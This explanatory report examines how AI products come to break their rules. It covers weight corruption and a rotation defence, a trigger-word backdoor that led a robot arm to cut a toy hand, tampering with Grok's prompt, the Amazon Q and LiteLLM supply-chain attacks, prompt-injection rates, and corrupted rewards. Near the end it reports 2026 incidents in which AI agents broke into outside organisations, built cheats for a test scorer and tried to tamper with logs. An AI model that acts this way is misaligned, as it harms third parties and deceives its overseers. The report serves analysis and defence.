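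Neither of these attacks was tested on a model's refusals, but Coalson and colleagues (2025) reported that small, targeted changes to a language model's weights can remove its trained refusals.

### Making each wrong bit less harmful

Rotated Robustness, the defence that Liu and Chen propose, does not try to prevent wrong bits or find them. It rearranges the model's calculation so that no single weight has a very large effect. A layer of the model multiplies a list of incoming numbers, X, by a table of weights, W. The defence adds a rotation, Q, chosen so that QQᵀ = I, which means that Qᵀ undoes it. The result is then the same as before:

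XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Suppose the incoming numbers are 6 and 0 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so the weighted sum is 3. An error that adds 1 to the first weight raises the sum by 6, while the same error in the second weight has no effect. A rotation can turn the incoming numbers into 4.24 and 4.24 and the weights into 0.57 and 0.14. The sum is still 3, but adding 1 to either weight now raises it by 4.24.

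Real layers have thousands of channels, so the rotation can spread a large number much more thinly. The layer of Llama-2-7B where one bit had ruined the model has 4,096 channels, and its largest incoming number was 9.44. An even spread divides that number by √4096, or 64, leaving about 0.15 in each channel. Other channels can add to this, so 0.15 is not a strict upper limit. To save computing time, the defence measures the channels in advance and mixes the largest ones most thoroughly.

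Liu and Chen tested the defence on eight language models with between 125 million and about 14 billion weights. When they repeated the random-error trials on four of them, none of the protected models failed in 1,000 trials, and the highest perplexity was 15.52. They then chose the most damaging bits they could find and changed them one at a time. The unprotected models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 changes. Six of the eight protected models stayed below it for all 100 changes, and the other two passed it at the 79th and 99th.

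Much of the benefit comes from rotation in general. QuaRot, an earlier rotation method for compressing models, did about as well as the new method in the random trials and on the five largest models in the targeted test. The new method protected only the three smallest models clearly better. It also processed a user's input faster than QuaRot. On an Nvidia H200, the new method increased the time to process the input by 5.2% to 14.1% and the time to produce each token by 0.5% to 9.8%. It increased storage by less than 0.6%.

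The study also tested RADAR, a defence that calculates a checksum (a short summary number) for each group of 512 weights and disables any group whose checksum has changed. RADAR failed in every random trial. At that error rate, about 70% of the groups would contain at least one wrong bit, so RADAR itself probably disabled much of the model. It would do less harm when errors are rare, but an intruder who knows how it works can make two changes that together leave a group's checksum the same.

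Rotated Robustness protects the main tables of weights but not the scale factors, several smaller sets of numbers in the model, or the data that the defence itself uses. Liu and Chen tested it only on text models, and measured text prediction and multiple-choice accuracy, not refusals. In the soup example, a small change in r was enough to remove a refusal, and a model could keep a good perplexity after such a change. The defence also cannot stop someone from replacing the weights altogether. Because the rotation is designed to keep the model's behaviour the same, it will also preserve any backdoor the model already has.

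### Corruption before release

A backdoor can enter a model before its maker releases it, for example through poisoned training data. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built such a backdoor for robots that get their plans from a language model. The paper was accepted for IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

In this design, the language model is on a central server, and the intruder cannot change it. To adapt the model to a particular robot, the maker trains a small, separate set of numbers that the system adds to each request. The intruder plants several trigger words by supplying training data for this set or through access to its training. Any one of these words leads to a harmful plan.

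In tests of this attack on seven language models, the models produced the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases with a trigger and behaved normally in at least 99.4% of cases without one. Even with 20 triggers planted at once, other words set off the harmful behaviour only 1.6% of the time. An owner would therefore be unlikely to discover the backdoor by chance.

Five of the models also attempted ordinary household tasks in a simulator, with and without the backdoor. Every model's average success rate was slightly higher with the backdoor, but success rates on individual tasks changed much more. With the backdoor, Llama-2-7B's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An engineer who compared the two versions task by task would see a difference, but might attribute it to ordinary variation in training.

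Al Nahian and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a Universal Robots arm on a wheeled base, using a toy knife and a toy hand. When they asked it to serve an apple and included a trigger word, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and carried out a plan that ended with cutting the hand. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, mistakenly calls the machine a humanoid. Koetsier also describes the backdoor as almost impossible to detect, but the experiments do not establish this because the researchers left the testing of defences to later work.

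The demonstration shows that a real robot can carry out the harmful plan, but not that the plan would get past other safeguards. A plan checker such as RoboGuard might well reject a plan with an explicit step for cutting a hand. Harmful actions would be harder to catch this way in a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements and may produce no written plan to check. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes backdoors in such models, in which text triggers cause failures chosen by the attacker.

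#### Why a file check passes

A file integrity check calculates a short fingerprint from all the bits in a file and compares it with the fingerprint the maker published. If even one bit of the weights has changed since release, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ. But if a backdoor was already in the file when the maker calculated the fingerprint, the two will match and the file will pass. A digital signature has the same limit, because it does not show what the model learned.

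File checks also miss errors that arise after the computer has loaded the weights into memory, because the file on disk is still correct, as it was when fast16 altered engineering programs in memory. To find such an error, the owner has to check the weights in memory. Neither check would reveal a backdoor that was in the weights from the start.

With MuTRAP, an owner could check the large model on the server and find it genuine, because nobody has altered it. The backdoor is in the small set of added numbers, and there may be no clean version of that set to compare it with.

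Trying every trigger is not practical either. The triggers in the study were two tokens long, and Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens, which gives about a billion pairs. Testing them all with a single household task would take more than three years at ten requests a second. Defenders can search faster by looking for statistical traces of a trigger, though Al Nahian and colleagues argue that planting many triggers makes those traces weaker. If a maker suspects the training data, retraining the small set of weights on trusted data may be easier than searching for the trigger, but retraining an entire language model would cost far more.

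## Can an intact AI model break its rules because the software around it was changed?

People usually use a language model through a product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, in which ordinary programs assemble the model's input, check its output and carry out the actions specified in that output. Someone who changes those programs or their settings can make the product break its rules even if the model's weights are intact.

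### What surrounds the model

After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model's answer depends on them and on the text it receives. The answer can be written as

y = M_w(s, m, t, u)

where w is the weights, s is the system prompt, m is text from the product's memory, t is text that its tools return, such as a web page, and u is the user's message. A different s can therefore produce a different y with the same w. In the soup example, corrupted weights lowered the model's score for refusing by 2, and a new line in the system prompt could have the same effect.

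In tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than with no system prompt. Deleting those instructions would remove the improvement without changing the model.

The model's answer is only text. If the answer contains a request to send an email or make a payment, another program has to carry out that request, so a change to the software can also take effect after the model has finished. The table uses an imaginary assistant that pays a company's invoices and must not pay more than €500 without a manager's approval.

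| Part | Its normal job | Unauthorised change | Result with the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model to ask a manager about payments above €500 | Someone changes €500 to €50,000 | The model requests a €20,000 payment without asking |
| Filter | Blocks outgoing messages that contain bank details | Someone raises its threshold so that it blocks nothing | Bank details leave the company |
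| Tool connection | Links the command "save draft" to a program that stores a payment for review | Someone links the command to the program that pays | The model saves a draft and the money leaves |
| Permission setting | Holds large payments until a manager clicks "approve" | Someone removes the requirement | The model's request is enough |
| Memory | Stores suppliers' account numbers | Someone replaces a number | The model pays a stranger |
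| Update channel | Delivers new versions of the other parts | Someone sends a false update | Any of the results above |

Some of these changes are easier to contain than others. If only the system prompt changes, the permission setting still puts the €20,000 payment on hold. A false account number is harder to catch, because a €300 payment to a stranger breaks neither the rule in the prompt nor the one in the permission setting. The model's record of its own work doesn't reveal the altered tool connection, because it shows only a saved draft.

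### Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, in answers to unrelated questions. Newsday (2025) reports that users had asked about video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and got the same kind of reply. She suspected that someone had written the answer into the system, because chatbots usually vary their answers and Grok kept making nearly identical points.

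xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, largely confirmed this. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person, publish the added text or explain how it had passed. Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but that is not evidence, since nothing suggests that the model had any inside information.

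xAI's statement does not say how long the change lasted. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* both put the episode at a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies.

xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The company had a similar problem in February, when Grok received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder blamed that incident on an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation.

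The May change was easy to notice because it affected answers about baseball. An instruction that applied only to questions about South African politics might have lasted much longer, because users would have had little reason to suspect that anyone had added it.

#### A faulty update in July

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and this time xAI blamed its own update rather than an unauthorised change. The update was active for 16 hours and added old instructions to the bot's input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the fault to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning it runs before the model receives its input. According to NDTV, xAI said this code was independent of the language model.

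xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the input and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) quotes the result. The company blamed three instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people and one about matching the tone of the post that Grok was answering. By xAI's account, they led Grok to "ignore its core values" in some circumstances and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

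This is fairly good evidence that text outside the model set off the behaviour, although xAI ran the experiments itself and had an interest in clearing its model. The weights may still have mattered. Training affects how much a prompt can change a model's behaviour, so another model might have declined to post hate speech when given the same three lines.

The July failure also exposed a weakness in one of the controls from May, the publication of xAI's prompts. Willison noticed that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published history. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if the model receives the same text, and xAI was updating the public copy by hand.

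### The altered Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can install as a code editor extension. In July 2025, an intruder got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the extension. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon Web Services, explains that an access token in the system that builds the extension had broader permissions than it needed. The intruder used the token to add the malicious code to the extension's public source code, and the next release automatically included it.

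The code ran when a programmer started the extension. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, it was supposed to call the assistant's command-line tool, but a syntax error made the call fail. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had not changed any customer's system. The company withdrew the version, replaced the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

According to a 404 Media report quoted by SC Media, the intruder called the code a wiper (malware that deletes data) and claimed to have made it defective on purpose as a warning. A deliberate mistake and an accidental one would look the same in the code, so AWS's findings neither support nor contradict the claim.

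Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the intruder changed the model or its trained restrictions. The intruder planned to use the assistant to cause damage by sending it a request from software it normally serves. The request never reached the model, so whether it would have refused is unknown. A refusal would not have made the computer safe, because someone who can run code in a programmer's editor can often delete files without help from an AI.

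### The LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use language models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026 intruders uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python packages, and this time the malicious code worked.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer write that the intruders got in through Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up a compromised one. Trivy ran in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases, and the publishing passwords were stored there, so the intruders could take them.

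They then uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. The same was true of Thompson's compiler, but this attack was much simpler because the intruders only had to publish packages that did not match the source. Comparing the packages with the source would have revealed the tampering.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched computers for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and sent them to a website that imitated LiteLLM's own. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, adds that it gave the intruders a hidden way back into the computer. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, warned in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it could also spread through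 groups of linked servers.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, which is about 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, or about 780 a minute over the longer period. Programmers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions, so the lower rate is more plausible. The number of affected computers is unknown because one computer may download a package many times.

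Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made server image were safe because the image specified exact package versions. PyPI advises programmers to do the same, and to wait a few days before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have avoided both altered versions, though waiting can delay an urgent security fix.

None of these accounts reports any change to a model's restrictions. The malware stole secrets from the computers it ran on. But both versions also contained malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway, the program that passes requests to a model and returns the answers. Code in that position could delete a safety instruction from a system prompt or rewrite an answer on its way back, and the company that runs the model would see only an ordinary request. An intruder might also use the stolen keys later to change another product's prompts or permissions.

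### How a compromise differs from prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker puts hostile instructions in text that an AI product is allowed to read, such as a web page or an email, without altering any code or settings. For example, the invoice assistant might open a supplier's email and follow a hidden instruction to pay a different account, because the model treats information in the email as a command. Its system prompt, filters and weights may all be unchanged.

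A model with a compromised system prompt may make no mistake. It follows the instructions that appear where its operator's instructions belong, and it usually cannot tell that someone else wrote them. Restoring the original prompt ends the compromise, whereas deleting a hostile email leaves the assistant just as vulnerable to the next one.

Amazon Q has had both problems. The July 2025 extension contained code that an intruder had added. That October, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) dealt with prompt injection in the same assistant, which could occur when a user had it open a malicious file during a chat. The assistant could run some commands without the user's confirmation, so a successful injection could have effects outside the chat. The software was working as released, and the remedy was to change its design.

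An injection attack can lead to an unauthorised change in stored data. If the invoice assistant reads the hostile email and saves the false account number in its memory, the number will remain there after someone deletes the email. The reverse happened in July 2025, when a change to Grok's software made the model copy the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones, which had already been reaching it through a permitted channel.

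A hostile file can also bypass the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software beneath Amazon Q that could let commands in a project's configuration files run when a user opened the project and agreed to trust it. As with the Go2's phone app, training the model better would not prevent this.

### How well current models resist injection

AI models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan that gives an attacker up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). The rate for the previous Opus model, 4.8, was 5.5% (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). In Anthropic's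 own test of Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.

Newer models seem to have kept or extended these gains. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

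Developers produced many of these figures themselves, so Gray Swan's independent tracker is a useful check. It shows large differences between models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

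The number of attempts matters as well. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the rate after 15 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%

The measured rate was 20.0%. Some attacks probably fail no matter how often an attacker repeats them, while others succeed within a few tries. A model can therefore be easy to fool on a few tasks even when the average rate is low, and attackers will look for those tasks.

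Even 2% is too high for an assistant with access to a bank account. If attackers made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 such assistants and the test rate held, they would succeed against about 20. Schneier still considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, though defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

These rates also come from tests that put hostile text into a product whose software is intact, so they do not measure what happens after an intruder rewrites the system prompt or turns off a filter.

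### Why a test of the model is not enough

The same model can be safe in one product and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The weights were the same in every test. An intruder who switched off the safeguards in the second setting would have raised the attackers' success rate by more than 20 percentage points, and retesting the model alone would not have detected the change.

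Developers already distinguish protections in the model from protections in the product built around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists safety training as a model protection, and lists sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated part of a computer, and limits on network access as product protections. Testing only the model's protections provides no evidence about the product's, and can make the product look less safe than it is. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5's behaviour as an agent without the additional safeguards that it uses in production, so customers may have more protection than those results suggest, provided that the safeguards are running.

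TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends testing the tools a product uses to retrieve files and browse the web, as well as the model. This improves on testing the model alone, but it covers only the versions the testers had. If each of the six parts in the invoice example had ten possible versions, there would be a million combinations, and a real system prompt can contain almost any text. The product can also change after the test. Grok's prompt changed in the middle of the night, and on 24 March a programmer who repeated the previous day's command to install LiteLLM could receive malware.

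A tester can prepare for some of these changes by giving the model hostile system prompts and measuring how often it still refuses. The more often it refuses, the less an intruder could achieve by rewriting the prompt. But even a model that refused every time would not stop an attack through the altered tool connection, because the model correctly saves the €20,000 payment as a draft and the other program then pays it.

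## How does a corrupted system differ from one that intends harm?

A bank statement shows that the invoice assistant paid €20,000 without a manager's approval. The statement alone doesn't show whether the model chose to make the payment, or chose to save a draft while an altered tool connection sent the money. The two cases differ in what the model intended. People normally speak of intention in relation to minds, but researchers have proposed definitions that also work for machines.

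### Two definitions of intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. An agent is anything that chooses between actions. The paper represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

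In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 units to Louis, while Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would not plant the bomb if it had no effect on Rufus, so he intends to kill Rufus. He would plant it whether or not it affected Sibella, so he does not intend her death, even if he expects it.

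The simple idea fails if each death is worth 50 units to Louis and either is reason enough to act. He would then plant the bomb even if it could affect only Rufus or only Sibella, so by this test he intended neither death. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would leave him no reason to act if he could not affect them, which here is both deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an intended outcome must be the best one the agent thought possible, so a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death.

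*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work. Under its basic definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

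In symbols, let π be the way the agent acted, π′ an alternative, U the total utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intended Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have caused it]

and no smaller set passes the test. E stands for the expected value, the average over everything the agent thinks might happen. The complete version also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed.

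That detail matters for a program that recommends videos and scores points when people watch. It scores highest when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. Ward and colleagues point out that the 2018 definition wrongly implies that the program intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. Their own definition counts only cases where the program's choice made a difference.

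The same calculation applies to the cup-washing robot. Suppose it squeezes a person's hand, and the person pulls the hand out of the sink. The robot gains 10 points for a clear sink, loses 1 for squeezing, and loses none for an injury, so squeezing scores 9 and waiting scores 0. If the person were certain to remove the hand anyway, waiting would score 10 and the robot would wait, so it intended to clear the sink. If the hand were certain to be injured but stayed in the sink, waiting would still score 0 and the robot would still squeeze, so the injury was a side effect. A machine can hurt someone on purpose, in the everyday sense, without meeting this definition of intending the injury. Ward and colleagues note that the law also has a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects.

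### Intention without consciousness

The robot does not need feelings or awareness for any of these calculations. Its belief about the hand can be the estimate x̂ in its memory, and its aim can be an outcome that its choices keep producing as circumstances change.

Engineers often cannot read a trained model's beliefs or utility function from its weights. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition of intent, based on behaviour alone. A researcher observes a system, then arranges for one outcome to happen whatever the system does. If the system then behaves differently, this is evidence that it intended the outcome.

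They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained program, it continued to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been its aim. A program trained with the coin in many different places changed its route.

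Ward and colleagues also told the language model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana first. When the user said "apple" instead, the hints continued.

Another trial exposed a weakness in the method. GPT-4 translated a French text about making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have revealed what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. The test is reliable only if the researcher changes only the outcome.

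The behavioural definition also covers very simple machines. Under it, a thermostat intends warmth because it stops heating a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition is broad and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent.

### Four explanations for one injury

Suppose the cup-washing robot closes its gripper on someone's hand. There are at least four possible explanations.

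- **False belief.** Altered camera firmware makes the robot's estimate show a cup where the hand is. Closing the gripper would have been the right choice for a cup.
- **Replaced command.** The estimate is correct and the robot's computer orders the gripper to open, but altered motor firmware closes it.
- **Aim acquired in training.** The training rewarded clean cups per hour and ignored injuries, so the robot learned to squeeze hands that were in the way. Nobody altered anything.
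- **Planted aim.** An attacker planted a backdoor in the model, and a trigger word makes it choose to squeeze the hand.

In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis is driving to murder his uncle when he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was and would have preferred not to hit anyone. A robot with a false estimate may likewise cause an outcome that its aims would have ruled out.

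The closest parallel to the replaced command is their example of an epileptic seizure, which the person does not intend, since they could not have done otherwise. Similarly, the gripper closes no matter which command the robot's computer selects.

A system is harder to classify when an attacker has planted a harmful aim in it. Suppose malware makes a robot injure a person's hand. If the robot adjusts its grip until the hand is injured, and stops if the hand is already injured, its behaviour meets the test for intending the injury. If the attacker's trigger just sets off a fixed movement, which the robot repeats even when no hand is there, only the attacker intends the injury.

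### How two classifications divide the causes

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts dangerous systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and by cause. The four causes are a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment and the system's own development, so there are eight pathways in total. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used this scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

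*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), divides risks into four areas according to who, if anyone, has bad intentions. In misuse, a user instructs an AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

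The table puts each explanation in the closest category. It lists the false belief twice, once for a broken sensor and once for altered firmware.

| Explanation | Yampolskiy's scheme | Google DeepMind's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| False belief from a broken sensor | Environment, after deployment | Mistake |
| False belief from altered firmware | On purpose, after deployment | Mistake by the AI, but with an attacker behind it |
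| Replaced command | On purpose, after deployment | No close match |
| Aim acquired in training | By mistake, before deployment | Misalignment |
| Planted aim | On purpose, before deployment | Misalignment, with an attacker behind it |

Yampolskiy uses a single category for AIs that have been hacked, infected with a virus or lied to. This makes sense for assigning blame but not for choosing a repair, because replacing the program would not help an AI that is still being lied to. His scheme also separates bits flipped by an attacker from bits flipped by cosmic radiation, although reloading the weights repairs both.

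The Google DeepMind scheme groups risks by remedy, which is more useful to a repair team, but it has no obvious place for replaced commands. An intruder in the motor firmware does not instruct the AI, and the AI neither chooses the harm nor makes an error. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything. They also assume that mistakes involve no adversary, and say ordinary safety engineering works well for them. That assumption fails when an attacker chooses the false sensor readings.

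### When the reward is false

A false reading can also become a bad aim, if a system learns from it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward R(s), which expresses what the designers want in state s, from the observed reward R̂(s), the number that reaches the program:

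R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

C_s describes how the reward is corrupted in state s. If nothing is wrong in that state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The observed reward is then 1, the highest possible, although the true reward may be close to 0. An intruder who altered the sensor's firmware could cause the same error.

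Everitt and colleagues prove that no program can solve this problem in general. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Because the program observes the same rewards in both worlds, it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of g over t steps in one world, it collects t − g in the other, so any strategy that does well in one does badly in the other.

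They measure regret, the amount of true reward a program loses compared with one that is told which world it is in. Any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy. The household robot might treat the shower's reward as suspect and bake cakes instead, but without more information it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" then simplifies the problem by limiting the number of corrupt states, where the observed reward differs from the true one. It compares a program that tries to maximise the observed reward with one that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. Both can still settle in the same corrupt state and lose almost all the reward available. With n states at risk, the average loss per step can reach 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 out of a possible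 1 when n is 100. A program with the right aim but a false belief can therefore behave exactly like one with the wrong aim.

Extra information can let a program tell true rewards from corrupt ones. Suppose at most q states are corrupt and the program can learn about one state from another. Everitt and colleagues show that it can work out the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states. With one corrupt state, observations from three states are enough, because at least two will agree on the true reward. For example, the household robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

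The program that seeks the true reward would then leave the shower. The other would stay, because the number it maximises is still highest there. But the vote works only while the limit q holds. If an attacker corrupts every source consistently, the result looks the same as no corruption, as it did with the two sensors that both read 13.

A program without extra information can reduce the damage by choosing at random among many highly rated states instead of always taking the top one, so an attacker who inflates the rewards of a few states can no longer be sure of attracting the program to them. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, the program's average loss is at most about 0.06.

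The repair also depends on when the sensor was faulty. If it was faulty while the robot trained, the preference for the shower may now be in the robot's weights, and a new sensor will not remove it until the robot trains again.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, a program that lowered the aircraft's nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) seemed dangerously high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

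Indonesian investigators found that the sensor in the first crash read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error. On the Ethiopian aircraft, one sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off while the other read about 15. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it.

Nobody had tampered with the MCAS software, and it had no goal that a crash would serve. It activated only because the measured angle of attack was wrong, which makes it a clear case of false belief. Reinstalling it would not have helped, because the installed copy was already the one Boeing had released. Boeing's revised version compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more.

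In the Indonesian case, mechanics had replaced the sensor shortly before the crash, and the replacement had the calibration error. Changing a suspect part is therefore a valid test of the false-belief explanation only if investigators verify that the new part works correctly.

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. Neither company blamed malware in its models.

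On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

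A model given a practice target to attack may attack a real one if a configuration error connects the test to the wrong network. Such an error makes it plausible that the models mistook a real target for a practice one, but it does not show whether their behaviour depended on that mistake. Investigators would need to look at what each model did once it had evidence that the target was real. Stopping would be consistent with a mistaken belief, while continuing would suggest that whether the target was real did not affect the model's choices.

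The OpenAI case is harder to explain this way. In July, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's text, reposted by beSpacific (2026).

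Redwood investigator Ryan Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

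Attempts to alter logs suggest that an agent did not believe the activity was allowed. At least one agent refused to take part and called another agent's uploads to Hugging Face malicious, so some agents had the information they needed to recognise the problem.

Reports differ on the agents' goal. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. According to noze, METR's reconstruction is that they were trying to find out how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents broke in to get a better score, and no one has suggested that they aimed to damage Hugging Face. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent also intends the necessary steps towards its goal. Their example is a robot that resists being switched off because it could not fetch coffee otherwise. By that definition, the agents intended the break-in, but any harm to Hugging Face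 was a side effect.

An agent's record of its own reasoning may be false, so it is imperfect evidence of the agent's motives. The investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to noze. A behavioural test would be to give similar agents full information about the scorer and see whether they still attack.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) graded incidents separately on how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and on what it did to avoid detection. The Decoder reports that METR now wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

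### Tests that can separate the explanations

Suppose engineers in a workshop have the robot that injured the hand, and a dummy hand to test it on. They can reinstall all its software and firmware except the weights, or give it accurate measurements from an independent source. They can also put an untouched robot of the same model in the same situation, and compare the first robot's weights with the maker's copy. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

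| Explanation | Restore clean software | Supply truthful inputs | Compare with an identical unit | Check the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Harm stops if altered code caused it, but continues if a sensor is broken | Harm stops | The other robot is safe | They match |
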